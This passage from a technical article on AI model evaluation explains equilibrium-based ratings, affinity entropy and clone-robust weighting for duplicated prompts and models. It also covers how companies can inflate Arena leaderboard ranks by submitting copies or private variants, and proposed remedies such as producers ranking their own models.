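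These models are more than two years old, so the result is useful as a demonstration of the method and not as a guide to current models. It also shows how much information a tie can hide. White and colleagues later published these scores for versions of the four models, using a partly updated set of questions:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | Llama 3.1 405B |
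|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 51.1 |
| Coding | 60.8 | 51.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| Data analysis | 56.7 | 52.9 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| Instructions | 68.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 | 72.8 |
| Language | 53.2 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Math | 53.3 | 48.2 | 57.4 | 40.5 |
| Reasoning | 57.2 | 53.9 | 47.9 | 52.8 |

Claude leads by more than four points on average and comes first in four of the six categories. GPT-4o leads in none, and outscores Claude only on following instructions, by 0.6 points. GPT-4o was probably in the tie only because the ratings treated each of the 18 tasks separately, so a strength in one kind of puzzle could count on its own. Ratings based on the six categories might well have separated the two models. Exact copies of a task don't change deviation ratings, but an evaluator still has to decide how finely to divide the tasks.

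Noise could also create apparent strengths. Each task has between 40 and 100 questions, and a score of about 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Marris and colleagues defend ties on the grounds that models with different strengths cannot be ordered without further assumptions. This is reasonable for a general leaderboard, but someone buying a single model needs an order. A buyer who mainly wants code can look at the breakdown by task or average the relevant scores. The ties can also look odd. In their 2022 paper, Marris and colleagues rated football clubs from the 2018/19 Premier League season using equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game. Manchester City tied with Leicester and Crystal Palace, two mid-table clubs, because their results formed a cycle.

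Some ties may come from letting the players coordinate. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* rated 17 models, and the top three tied under a coarse correlated equilibrium, which allows coordination, but not under a Nash equilibrium. The paper selected the Nash equilibrium using affinity entropy, a measure of spread that takes similar strategies into account.

### How to pay the task player

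An evaluator has to choose a payoff for the task player, because a task has no natural payoff. In the two-player version of Nash averaging, the task player gets a higher payoff when the agent scores lower. If a benchmark contains an impossible task, on which every agent scores 0, the task player can always choose it, and all agents tie. In the three-player game, the impossible task gives the task player a payoff of 0 because all agents score the same on it, so it can't hide a difference between agents on another task.

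A task's overall difficulty also has no effect in the three-player game. If every model scores ten points lower on one task than on another, the differences between models are the same on both, so the tasks are exact clones. In the two-player game, the task player would always prefer the harder task.

Marris and colleagues compared the two versions on published Atari results for 20 agents. In the two-player game, four agents tied for first. In the three-player game, Agent57, MuZero and a variant of R2D2 tied for first, and each was much better than the other two on at least one Atari game. Human players ranked 18th by uniform average but seventh by deviation rating in the three-player game, because they did fairly well on games where most programs did poorly.

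The ratings also depend on the units of the task player's payoff. In a made-up example, model X outscores model Y by 0.9 on one task, and Y outscores X by 1 on another. If the task player's payoff is the difference between the two models' scores, the algorithm rates Y at −0.06 and X at −0.30. If the payoff is ten times the difference, X and Y tie at −0.32. Changing one player's units doesn't change which distributions are equilibria, but it can change which equilibria the algorithm selects, because the algorithm minimises the largest gain over all players.

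A small change in the scores can also change the ratings a lot. With the original payment, if X's lead on its better task is 0.99, the ratings are about −0.01 for Y and −0.33 for X. If the lead is exactly 1, the two tasks are equally attractive to the task player, and both models have a rating of −0.5.

### Choosing which policies to keep

Marris and colleagues also tested whether deviation ratings help improve a population. They started with eight random policies for each player. In every round, they computed the payoffs between the policies, rated the policies, and replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They then measured how far the population was from an equilibrium of the full game by adding up the most each player could gain by deviating to any policy, including ones outside the population.

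This procedure was run on three-player Kuhn poker, which is zero-sum, and on Sheriff, a negotiation game that is not. The distance to equilibrium fell with both deviation ratings and uniform averages in Kuhn poker, but only with deviation ratings in Sheriff. Average payoffs declined by similar amounts under both methods.

The result for Sheriff suggests that uniform averages can be a poor guide when players' interests partly agree. But Sheriff is only one game, and the measure of success favours deviation ratings, because the distance to equilibrium is itself a sum of deviation gains. The new policies were also random, whereas developers normally train new agents to improve on existing ones.

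### The size of the payoff table

The algorithm needs a payoff for every joint choice, and the number of joint choices is the product of the numbers of strategies. *Position* (2026) collected results for 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets. If two players each choose a model and a third chooses a dataset, the game has 58 × 58 × 21, or 70,644, joint choices. A linear program can handle this many, and evaluators need only 1,218 measured scores to calculate the payoffs, because each payoff is the difference between two scores.

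Comparing models in pairs requires more judgements. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with eight judgements for each of the 136 pairs on each prompt, or about 544,000 in total. Chatbot Arena's votes cannot provide all these comparisons because each vote compares only two models on a prompt, so Marris and colleagues used LiveBench instead.

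The table also grows exponentially with the number of players. With 20 strategies each, five players have 3.2 million joint choices and ten have about 10 trillion. Marris and colleagues shrink the linear program by merging joint choices that have the same effect on every gain, which helps most when players are interchangeable or strategies are copies of each other.

Some games with many players have a compact description that makes the full table unnecessary. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) notes that fast algorithms can find a coarse correlated equilibrium in such games, but proves that finding one whose total payoff is better than the worst possible is NP-hard. No fast algorithm can therefore do this in general unless P = NP. This shows that finding an equilibrium with a particular property can be much harder than finding any equilibrium. It does not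 rule out a fast way to compute deviation ratings in these games, because the proof concerns total payoffs, not deviation gains.

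## Near-copies and duplicated prompts in a language model comparison

Deviation ratings avoid having to choose among equilibria. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, instead proposes a different rule for choosing one, under which exact copies of a strategy don't affect the result. The researchers tested the method by adding hundreds of copied prompts to a comparison of language models. With near-copies, the result depends on how similar two strategies must be to count as one.

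### A king, a rebel and a prompt

The game has three players. One picks a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each pick a model to answer it. A judge compares the answers, and the king's payoff is between −1 and +1, depending on how strongly the judge prefers the king's answer. The prompt player earns the absolute value of the king's payoff, like the task player in the LiveBench game. The rebel earns the negative of the king's payoff, or −1 if both pick the same model.

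Without this exception, the king and the rebel could both settle on the same strong model. The prompt player would then get 0 for every prompt, and the equilibrium would be little help in identifying which prompts matter. The exception forces the rebel to look for the best alternative to the king's model. A model's rating is the king's gain from deviating to that model at the selected equilibrium.

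With the paper's 17 models and 500 prompts, the game has many equilibria. On each of five prompts, one model beats all 16 others by the same margin. Each of these prompts forms an equilibrium with its winning model and any one of the other models, giving 80 equilibria that each depend on a single prompt. The winner is Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of the five prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two and Gemini 1.5 Flash on one, so the choice of equilibrium can affect which model comes first.

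### An entropy that discounts copies

The maximum-entropy rule normally uses Shannon entropy, the standard measure of spread, which counts a copy of an option as a separate option. The paper shows why this matters using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 12. The game has three equilibria. In one, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. In each of the other two, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight.

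The first equilibrium has an entropy of 0.57, and the others have 0. If each driver gets a second, identical way to go straight, the drivers can split probability between the two copies, which raises the entropy of the first equilibrium to 0.689 and that of the others to 0.693. The rule therefore now selects an equilibrium in which one driver always swerves. Swerving and going straight used to be equally good, but going straight is now worse by 11 for that driver.

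Affinity entropy replaces Shannon entropy with a measure that takes similarity into account. For two strategies $j$ and $k$ of the same player, let $D_{jk}$ be the average squared difference between their payoffs over all combinations of the other players' choices. A formula called a kernel turns this into a similarity:

$$K_{jk} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_{jk}}{(2\sigma)^2}\right).$$

Strategies with identical payoffs have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as their payoffs diverge. The kernel width $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls. The general definition of affinity entropy has a parameter $p$ between 0 and 1. The researchers used $p = 1$, for which the entropy of a distribution $x$ simplifies to

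$$H(x) = 1 - \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}\,x_j x_k,$$

where $c_{jk}$ is the cosine similarity between columns $j$ and $k$ of the table of similarities. It is 1 for exact clones and 0 if no strategy resembles both $j$ and $k$. If any two strategies are either exact clones or completely different, $H(x)$ is the probability that two independent draws from $x$ give strategies that are not copies of each other.

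Suppose a player has an option A and nine copies of an option B. Shannon entropy is highest when all ten have equal probability, which gives A 10% and the copies of B 90%. With $a$ for A's probability and $b$ for the total probability of the copies, affinity entropy is

$$H = 1 - a^2 - b^2.$$

This is 0.18 for the 10–90 split and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when A and B each get one half. It doesn't matter how the copies divide their half.

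The method uses this distribution as a starting point. Each player maximises the expected payoff minus a penalty for departing from it, and the algorithm gradually reduces the penalty until the players are close to a Nash equilibrium. In the driving game, a driver whose "left" is listed twice starts by keeping left half the time instead of two thirds, so the two sides stay tied. For coarse correlated equilibria, the method picks the one closest to the starting distribution.

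The researchers also checked whether the selected Nash equilibrium was a sensible choice. They found 127 other equilibria with different ratings and calculated how well the players would do if some might follow a different equilibrium from the others. Many equilibria did badly in this test, while the selected one gave the players the highest combined payoff.

### Copying the leader's worst prompts

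The 500 prompts came from Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose developers chose prompts that separate strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of answers equally often in both orders, in case it favoured the first answer. It was also one of the 17 models and ranked first.

The researchers then tried to lower Gemini's ranking by copying prompts on which it did badly. They drew the copies at random, and each drop of 0.1 in Gemini's average payoff on a prompt made that prompt about 2.7 times as likely to be copied. With 250 copies added, a third of all prompts, Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking. It stayed first under both equilibrium methods even with 500 copies.

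Without the copies, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. The method's stability therefore did not come from ranking the models very differently from Elo.

As a control, the researchers ran the same equilibrium methods with Shannon entropy. The copies then changed the rankings, so using an equilibrium was not enough by itself to prevent this.

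The theory predicts that exact copies have no effect, so the experiment mainly confirms that the approximate solver works on a game of this size. The drop in the Elo ranking is closer to a worst case, because ordinary duplicates would not all count against the same model. Evaluators disagree about whether copied prompts should count, and this experiment cannot settle this.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was also both judge and winner, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers. Later studies support this concern. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four families of open-weight models. Each judge supported its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The difference was largest for Gemma 2, which, like Gemini, comes from Google. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar bias in a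 comparison of medical answers, where hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of it.

Gemini's first place is therefore uncertain. The evidence for the effect of the copies is stronger, because the results with and without them come from the same judgements.

### Maximising Elo narrows skills

An uneven mix of prompts can also influence which skills developers work on. The same paper explores this with a simulation in which each prompt tests a mixture of independent skills and each model has a level of competence in each. The difference between two models on a prompt is the difference between their competences in each skill, weighted by how much the prompt tests that skill.

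In every round, a simulated developer tries random improvements until a new model ranks first, and this model joins the population. The prompts stay fixed in one version of the simulation, while in the other each round also adds the best of 64 random prompts. When the models have Elo ratings, the best prompt is the one that separates the existing models most on average, which resembles how Arena-Hard's developers chose their prompts.

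Over 32 trials, maximising Elo made the models steadily more specialised, and adding prompts made this worse. To see why, suppose the average prompt is 40% coding, 30% writing and 30% mathematics. One unit of improvement in coding raises a model's average result by 0.4, compared with 0.3 for writing or mathematics, so a developer who cares only about the average should put all their effort into coding. The models then differ most in coding, so coding prompts separate them best, and the selection rule adds more of those.

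Equilibrium ratings preserved a wider range of skills. Once the leading models are all good at coding, coding prompts no longer separate them, and the prompt player scores higher by testing another skill. A developer then has to improve that skill to reach first place.

The simulation shows how a rating can create this incentive, but not how strongly it affects real developers, who also care about customers, costs and other benchmarks. It also assumes that improving a skill never becomes harder. If progress in coding slowed as models improved, even a developer who maximised the average would eventually switch to writing or mathematics.

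### How similar is similar enough?

The guarantee for affinity entropy covers only exact copies. To test near-copies, the researchers added up to 1,000 copied prompts with random noise of up to 0.01 in their payoffs. They report that the equilibrium rankings "degrade gracefully", while the Elo ratings became increasingly skewed. The result is encouraging, but the kernel width makes it hard to attribute to affinity entropy.

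The evaluator chooses the kernel width, and the researchers set $\sigma^2$ to 0.000001 in all their experiments. According to the published formula, a copy with noise of up to 0.01 then typically has a similarity of about 0.0002 to its original. Affinity entropy therefore treats the copy as a new prompt, so the gradual decline probably comes more from the equilibrium itself than from the discount for similarity.

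Real duplicates would differ by more than this. Each prompt has 1,088 judgements, and changing one of them by a single step on the judge's scale, for example from a tie to a slight preference, would typically reduce the similarity between two otherwise identical prompts to about 0.001. If a user resubmitted an old prompt and the judge assessed the answers afresh, the method would almost certainly count it as new.

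A wider kernel would recognise such near-clones. Consider again option A and nine versions of B, but suppose that the versions' payoffs typically differ by 0.01 and that A is very different from all of them. This table applies the formulas above:

| Kernel variance $\sigma^2$ | Similarity between versions of B | A's starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | almost 0 | 10% |
| 0.00001 | 0.08 | 22% |
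| 0.0001 | 0.78 | 50% |

With the narrowest kernel, the nine versions count as nine separate options. With the widest, they count as one.

Widening the kernel also weakens the protection against exact copies. The proof assumes that any two strategies are either exact clones or completely different. Suppose instead that A and B have a similarity of 0.5 and that C resembles neither. Maximizing affinity entropy then gives C a probability of 47.4%. Giving the player eight exact copies of B should not change this probability, but it raises it slightly, to 48.9%.

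The average $D$ also counts each copied prompt separately, so adding copies makes two models look less alike if they differ mostly on the copied prompts. This has little effect with a very narrow kernel, because models with different results already have a similarity close to 0, but it can matter with a wide one. The researchers' narrow setting therefore protects the exact guarantee but excludes most real duplicates.

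The kernel's width determines how much two strategies' results must differ for the strategies to count as distinct. One reasonable approach would be to have the judge assess the same answers twice and set the width so that the two sets of results count as near-clones. Grouping prompts that test the same skill would require a wider kernel, and the payoffs alone don't determine how wide.

### Comparing wording instead of results

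The kernel compares results, but an evaluator can also compare the meanings of the prompts. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. The analysts converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and counted two prompts as duplicates if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They chose this threshold by reading examples and judging whether the users were asking the same thing.

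By this definition, about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any prompt from an earlier day. Many of the duplicates were greetings, with variations of "hi" making up 2.1% of the data. Others were popular test questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", which became more common when a new model came out. Users also often repeated their own prompts to see how other models would answer.

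Comparing prompts by their text can identify different duplicates than comparing them by their results. Two programming questions with different wording may separate the models in exactly the same way, while a small change to an arithmetic problem may make some models fail. A text-similarity threshold would miss the first pair and might wrongly merge the second, but it can be used before votes have produced any results to compare.

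Arena keeps some repeated prompts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a rule that limited each of the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000 in all, to 25 occurrences, which removed about 8.6% of the votes. A rule like this reduces the weight of prompts such as "hello" without requiring anyone to judge whether less common prompts are duplicates.

With a fixed threshold of 0.70, two prompts with a similarity of 0.70 count as duplicates but two with 0.69 do not, so a tiny difference in similarity can change their weights abruptly. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes weights that change gradually. Each task is a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Every location within a chosen radius of at least one task carries the same weight, which is divided equally among all tasks within that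 radius. A task's final weight is its share of the total.

For example, place three tasks on a line and set the radius to 1. One task is far away from the other two:

| Distance between the two close tasks | Weight of the distant task | Weight of each close task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 or more | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two close tasks gradually gain separate weight as they become less similar. Adding a near-clone affects only nearby tasks, except for a small change to the others that shrinks to zero as the near-clone approaches its original.

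Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that some requirements conflict. An evaluator might want a tight cluster of tasks to have almost the same total weight as a single task, and the tasks within it to have similar weights. Suppose that a cluster of three tasks should get half of the total weight. If two of the tasks are much closer to each other than to the third, they look like one task and its copy, so the third gets a quarter of the total weight and the other two get an eighth each. If all three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. This is true however tight the cluster is, so the first requirement can force very different weights on almost identical tasks. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep the weights of near-clones similar and let the cluster's total weight vary.

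In their method, the benchmark designer chooses the radius and the distance measure. As with the kernel width, the designer must decide what counts as similar before the mathematics can determine how to divide the weight.

### Near-clones in current rankings

Near-copies also affect ordinary benchmark averages. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, which reported six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, made up a third of the average but ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.96).

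When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the top model dropped to fourth. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. The new order is not necessarily better, because MMLU-Pro is not an exact copy of BBH and removing it discards some information. The similarity between the two benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. Their rank correlation was 0.97 among models in the Qwen family and 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters.

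Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that changing the mix of prompts can also move models up or down a ranking based on human votes from Arena.

Related models can also distort a score. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and scored how unusual each model's one-word answers were. The score is based on how often the other models gave the same answers, not on the answers' quality. An answer that half of the pool gives scores about one bit, and one that a quarter gives scores about two.

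Every model contributes its answers to the pool, so a developer with many models has more influence on which answers count as ordinary. The GPT family was the largest, with 16 models. If models in the same family tend to give the same answers, they make one another look less original. Parikh checked for this by scoring each model against a pool that excluded its whole family.

With its relatives removed, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.16 bits, meaning that its answers were on average about 10% rarer, and it moved from 25th to 17th place. Such a small change moved it eight places because many models had similar scores, and Parikh warns that neighbouring ranks are not meaningfully different. Across all 105 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.993, so relatives had little effect on the ranking as a whole.

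The census also shows how hard it can be to identify near-clones from limited data. Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared rare answers. No pair stood out after the test accounted for how often each model avoided the most popular answer and how obscure its alternatives were. But when Parikh combined the pairs by family, models from the same family shared more rare answers than expected. For 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the census, the most similar model came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected by chance.

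## Duplicate models on the Arena leaderboard

Identical language models get different scores because the votes are noisy, so a company that enters two copies can advertise the higher score. Copying can benefit the company even if the rating method handles exact duplicates correctly. Much of the evidence comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where companies decide how many versions of their models to submit.

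### From votes to ranks

Arena's users write their own prompts and vote without knowing which two models answered. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names after the vote, and later votes don't count. Arena then fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the votes. With $R_j$ for the rating of language model $j$ and $v_{jk}$ for the number of votes for $j$ over $k$, the fitted ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable, which means maximising

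$$\sum_{j\neq k} v_{jk}\,\ln\frac{e^{R_j}}{e^{R_j}+e^{R_k}}.$$

The fraction is the predicted probability that $j$ beats $k$. Arena publishes the ratings on an Elo-like scale. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 the fit has given less weight to frequent pairings, so that heavily sampled models do not dominate it.

In November 2025, Arena removed ties from the rank column, so every model now has a unique rank. Next to the rank is a "rank spread", the range of ranks that the uncertainty in the scores allows. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own.

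The uncertainty matters because the leading models have similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That is a lead of 56 Elo points, or about three points per place. A model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about six points, and halving that error takes 12,000 votes in total. Luck alone can therefore move a model by several places.

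### One model with two scores

In March 2025, for their paper *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena twice without disclosing that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

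Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. The intervals extend about 20 points in each direction. If they are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company that keeps the better of two such scores gains about six points on average over a company that submits once, even when the intervals overlap.

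Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in quality.

### Private testing

Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena under code names and see the scores before deciding what to release. Singh and colleagues sampled battles between January and March 2025 and identified ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterward. Meta had 43 in total, including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

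If a company tests $N$ variants and releases the one with the highest measured score, that score is the largest of $N$ noisy estimates, so on average it is higher than the score of a single variant, even if all the variants are identical. Arena's policy of publishing scores only for publicly available models doesn't prevent this selection, because the company sees the scores before choosing which variant to release.

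How much a company can gain this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation combines gains from luck with gains from finding variants that really are better. It counts only the gains from luck as bias, because helping a company find its better variants is part of a benchmark's job. When Arena simulated identical submissions, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

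A rough calculation supports Arena's figure of 11 points. The largest of 50 random draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points if the standard error is about six points. The gain from luck is therefore much smaller than 100 points, but 11 points still moves a model up three or four places near the top of the leaderboard.

Arena's main remedy is to collect fresh votes. Since September 2025 it has labelled a model's score "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release, and it removes the label once enough new votes have come in. How well this works depends on whether Arena still counts the old votes. Suppose a variant's score is 11 points too high by chance after 3,000 votes. Another 3,000 votes reduce the expected error to about 5.5 points if Arena pools all the votes, and to zero if it counts only the new ones. Arena's current policy, *Live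 and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not specify which method Arena uses. In July 2026, Arena recomputed the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. The current policy contains neither rule. It lets any company test several variants, subject to Arena's capacity, and Arena shares the results with the company privately. Arena did adopt a related proposal to keep a public list of retired models. The list began in June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

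Extra variants also bring in data. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, which raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts drawn from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

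### Another draw from the same noise

If customers and journalists look mainly at a company's best model, the company benefits from submitting copies even when every score is published, because each copy is another chance at a high score. Hays and colleagues study this case, assuming that all submissions are public and that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under these assumptions, there is one correct ranking, and the only source of error is the limited number of votes.

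They separate two effects of adding a copy. The first, which they call the lottery-ticket effect, never hurts the producer, because the copy gets its own votes and so another chance to be lucky. The second, which they call the new-competitor effect, is the change in the other models' ratings. The copy adds comparisons with every existing model, and the results shift the fitted ratings, which can help or hurt the producer.

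Their simplest example isolates the first effect. Suppose ten producers have one model each, all equally good. Each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits three copies, there are 12 entries with equal chances, and the producer owns three of them, so its chance rises to 3/12, or 25%. In general, with $n$ producers and $k$ copies, the chance is

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}.$$

| Copies from one producer | Its chance of first place | Each rival's chance | Average rank of its best copy |
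|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 8.3% | 3.25 |
| 9 | 50% | 5.6% | 1.9 |

All the entries are equally good and so have the same expected rating, which means the copies do not lower the rivals' ratings on average. Rivals come first less often only because more entries could get the top rating by chance.

When the models differ in quality, the new votes can raise or lower individual ratings. If the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly and data are unlimited, copies don't change the differences between ratings, so here the new-competitor effect comes only from having too few votes. Hays and colleagues prove that it fades as the numbers of models and votes per pair grow.

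They then prove that, under fairly general conditions, adding one more copy of a model raises its producer's expected benefit. The model must have at least some fixed chance of coming first on a leaderboard its producer cares about, such as the one for open-weight models, and there must be some fixed chance that none of the producer's models wins. There must also be enough models and enough votes per pair of models.

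The theorem requires many votes, even though votes reduce noise, because it holds a model's chance of winning fixed. As votes accumulate, a model keeps a real but uncertain chance only if its rivals are very close to it in quality. If one model is clearly better than the rest, enough votes settle the order, and adding copies of a model does not improve its chance of winning.

Clone invariance gives no protection against this, because two copies on Arena receive different votes and so look like two slightly different models.

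Companies can also get several chances at a high score with variants that are listed publicly. Arena often lists one model at several settings. In July 2026, for example, it added "high" and "max" versions of Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard. Such versions may differ in quality, and there are good reasons to list them separately, but luck also affects each version's score separately.

### Simulations with Arena's ratings

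To estimate how much copies would help on the real leaderboard, Hays and colleagues took a snapshot of Arena's largest leaderboards on 1 January 2026 and treated the published ratings as the true ones. For one model at a time, they added one to five copies, simulated votes between every pair of entries, refitted the ratings and recorded the rank of the best copy. They gave each pair the average number of votes per pair on that leaderboard.

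Some models rose by seven places or more with a single extra copy. Further copies helped too, but each added a little less. The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and conversations with several turns, where some models rose about eight places on average. These leaderboards all had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller on the general text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair.

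Fewer votes make each rating noisier, so the higher of two duplicates' ratings tends to be further above the model's average rating. Cutting the number of votes to a quarter doubles the typical error. The number of places gained depends on how many other models have similar ratings. If eight models lie within a few points of one another, a small random error can move a model past all of them. The strongest and weakest models gained almost nothing, probably because fewer models have ratings close to theirs. The strongest also have little room to rise, since a model that never falls below third place can gain at most two places.

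These figures are estimates for an idealised Arena, and they could be too low. Noise in the published ratings tends to spread the models out, so the true ratings are probably closer together than those in the simulation. The simulation also gives every new pair as many votes as the existing pairs have, but in practice copies would share a limited supply of votes, which would make all the ratings noisier. However, a reader who looks at the rank spread instead of the rank is less likely to be misled, because copies of one model will usually have overlapping spreads.

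### Producers rank their own models

Arena could try to detect and remove copies, but it cannot inspect the internals of most commercial models, and a producer could alter a copy slightly to avoid detection. Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank, which doesn't require knowing which models are copies.

Each producer submits a ranking of its own models. Arena fits the ratings $\hat R$ as usual and then corrects them so that no model scores above one that its producer ranked higher:

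$$\check R_j = \min\{\hat R_i : i = j, \text{ or the producer of } j \text{ ranked } i \text{ above } j\}.$$

For example, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, so the producer's best score under the present rules is 1069. Under the proposed method, the producer must choose which copy to list first before the votes come in. If it lists the 1069 copy first, neither score changes. If it lists the 1052 copy first, the other copy's score is capped at 1052. The producer cannot know in advance which copy will score higher, so on average it does no better than with a single submission.

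Likewise, among the ten equal producers, the one with three copies comes first only if the copy it listed first outscores all nine rivals. The chance of that is 10%, the same as without the extra copies.

Hays and colleagues prove that in the general case, with enough models and votes per pair, a producer can gain only slightly from any combination of copies and omissions over submitting each distinct model once, whatever ranking the producer submits. The small remaining gain comes from the new-competitor effect. In the simulations, the average gain from copying fell to about zero, although a few models on the leaderboards with few votes still rose by up to about two places.

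The correction also makes the ratings more accurate if producers rank their models correctly, because each model's true rating is then no higher than those of the models listed above it. If every estimate is within ten points of the true rating, the lowest estimate among a model and those listed above it is also within ten points of that model's true rating, so the correction cannot increase the largest error. In the simulations, the corrected ranking was often closer to the true one by dozens of swaps between neighbours, and it remained more accurate when producers made moderate mistakes.

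Serious mistakes are a bigger problem, because if a producer lists a weak model first, the cap holds down its better models no matter how many votes they receive. One variant of the method therefore applies the cap only when two models' confidence intervals overlap, so that clear evidence from voters overrides the producer's list.

Producers can also have a reason to misreport the order of their models. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model. Neither can win the overall leaderboard, but the open-weight model might win the open-weight leaderboard. If the company truthfully lists the closed model first, an unlucky score for the closed model drags down the open-weight one. Listing the open-weight model first protects it. This incentive becomes negligible as votes accumulate, but the method is most useful when votes are scarce. Applying the correction separately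 within each leaderboard removes the incentive at any number of votes, provided the company submits one copy of each model. However, two models could then appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

Hays and colleagues leave open a problem with live leaderboards. If a company can add models over time and revise its ranked list of them, it can submit a copy, check its score, and add another copy at the top of the list, repeating this until one does well. The method would need a rule against such revisions. It also relies on knowing which entries belong to the same company. Arena's current policy does not ask companies to rank their models.

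### Four copies in a bargaining contest

In the GLEE Competition (2026), held in August, agents played bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games against people and other agents. One account could run several agents, but the leaderboard listed each account only once, ranked by its highest-rated agent.

*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes one entry, an agent that follows fixed rules and uses no language model while playing. The team ran a primary agent and three replicas. For about two days, the replicas used modified rules so that the team could compare versions under the same conditions. After that, all four used the same final policy.

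| Agent | Games | Bargaining rating | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 117,280 | 2031 | 2056 |
| Replica 1 | 76,947 | 2168 | 2093 |
| Replica 2 | 76,943 | 1987 | 2033 |
| Replica 3 | 78,110 | 2231 | 2098 |

The account placed 26th of 71 because of replica 3, which finished 42 points ahead of the primary agent. If the organisers had required participants to name their main agent in advance, and this team had named its primary agent, the account's rating would have been 2056.

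The replicas' ratings differed despite tens of thousands of games each. Sampling noise would mostly average out over that many games, but each rating moves towards the latest results, so recent games probably count for more than early ones. The replicas also met different opponents, and the two days of modified rules may have had a lasting effect. Ratings of near-identical agents can therefore stay apart even with a lot of data, but this case doesn't show how much of the gap was luck.

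### When voters disagree

In Hays and colleagues' model of Arena, enough votes would remove the advantage of copying. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies a different problem, which remains even with unlimited votes. It concerns reward models, programs that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers while a language model is being trained. The usual way to fit a reward model is a version of Bradley-Terry that adds a small penalty on large scores and treats the votes as if everyone had the same tastes.

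A small made-up example shows what can go wrong when tastes differ. Three answers describe Paris by its romance, its art and its food. Suppose 70% of voters prefer romance to art and art to food, while 30% prefer art to food and food to romance. These are the percentages of votes that each answer wins:

| | Against romance | Against art | Against food | Average | Average with a second food answer |
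|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Art | 30 | – | 100 | 65 | 77 |
| Food | 30 | 0 | – | 15 | 27 |

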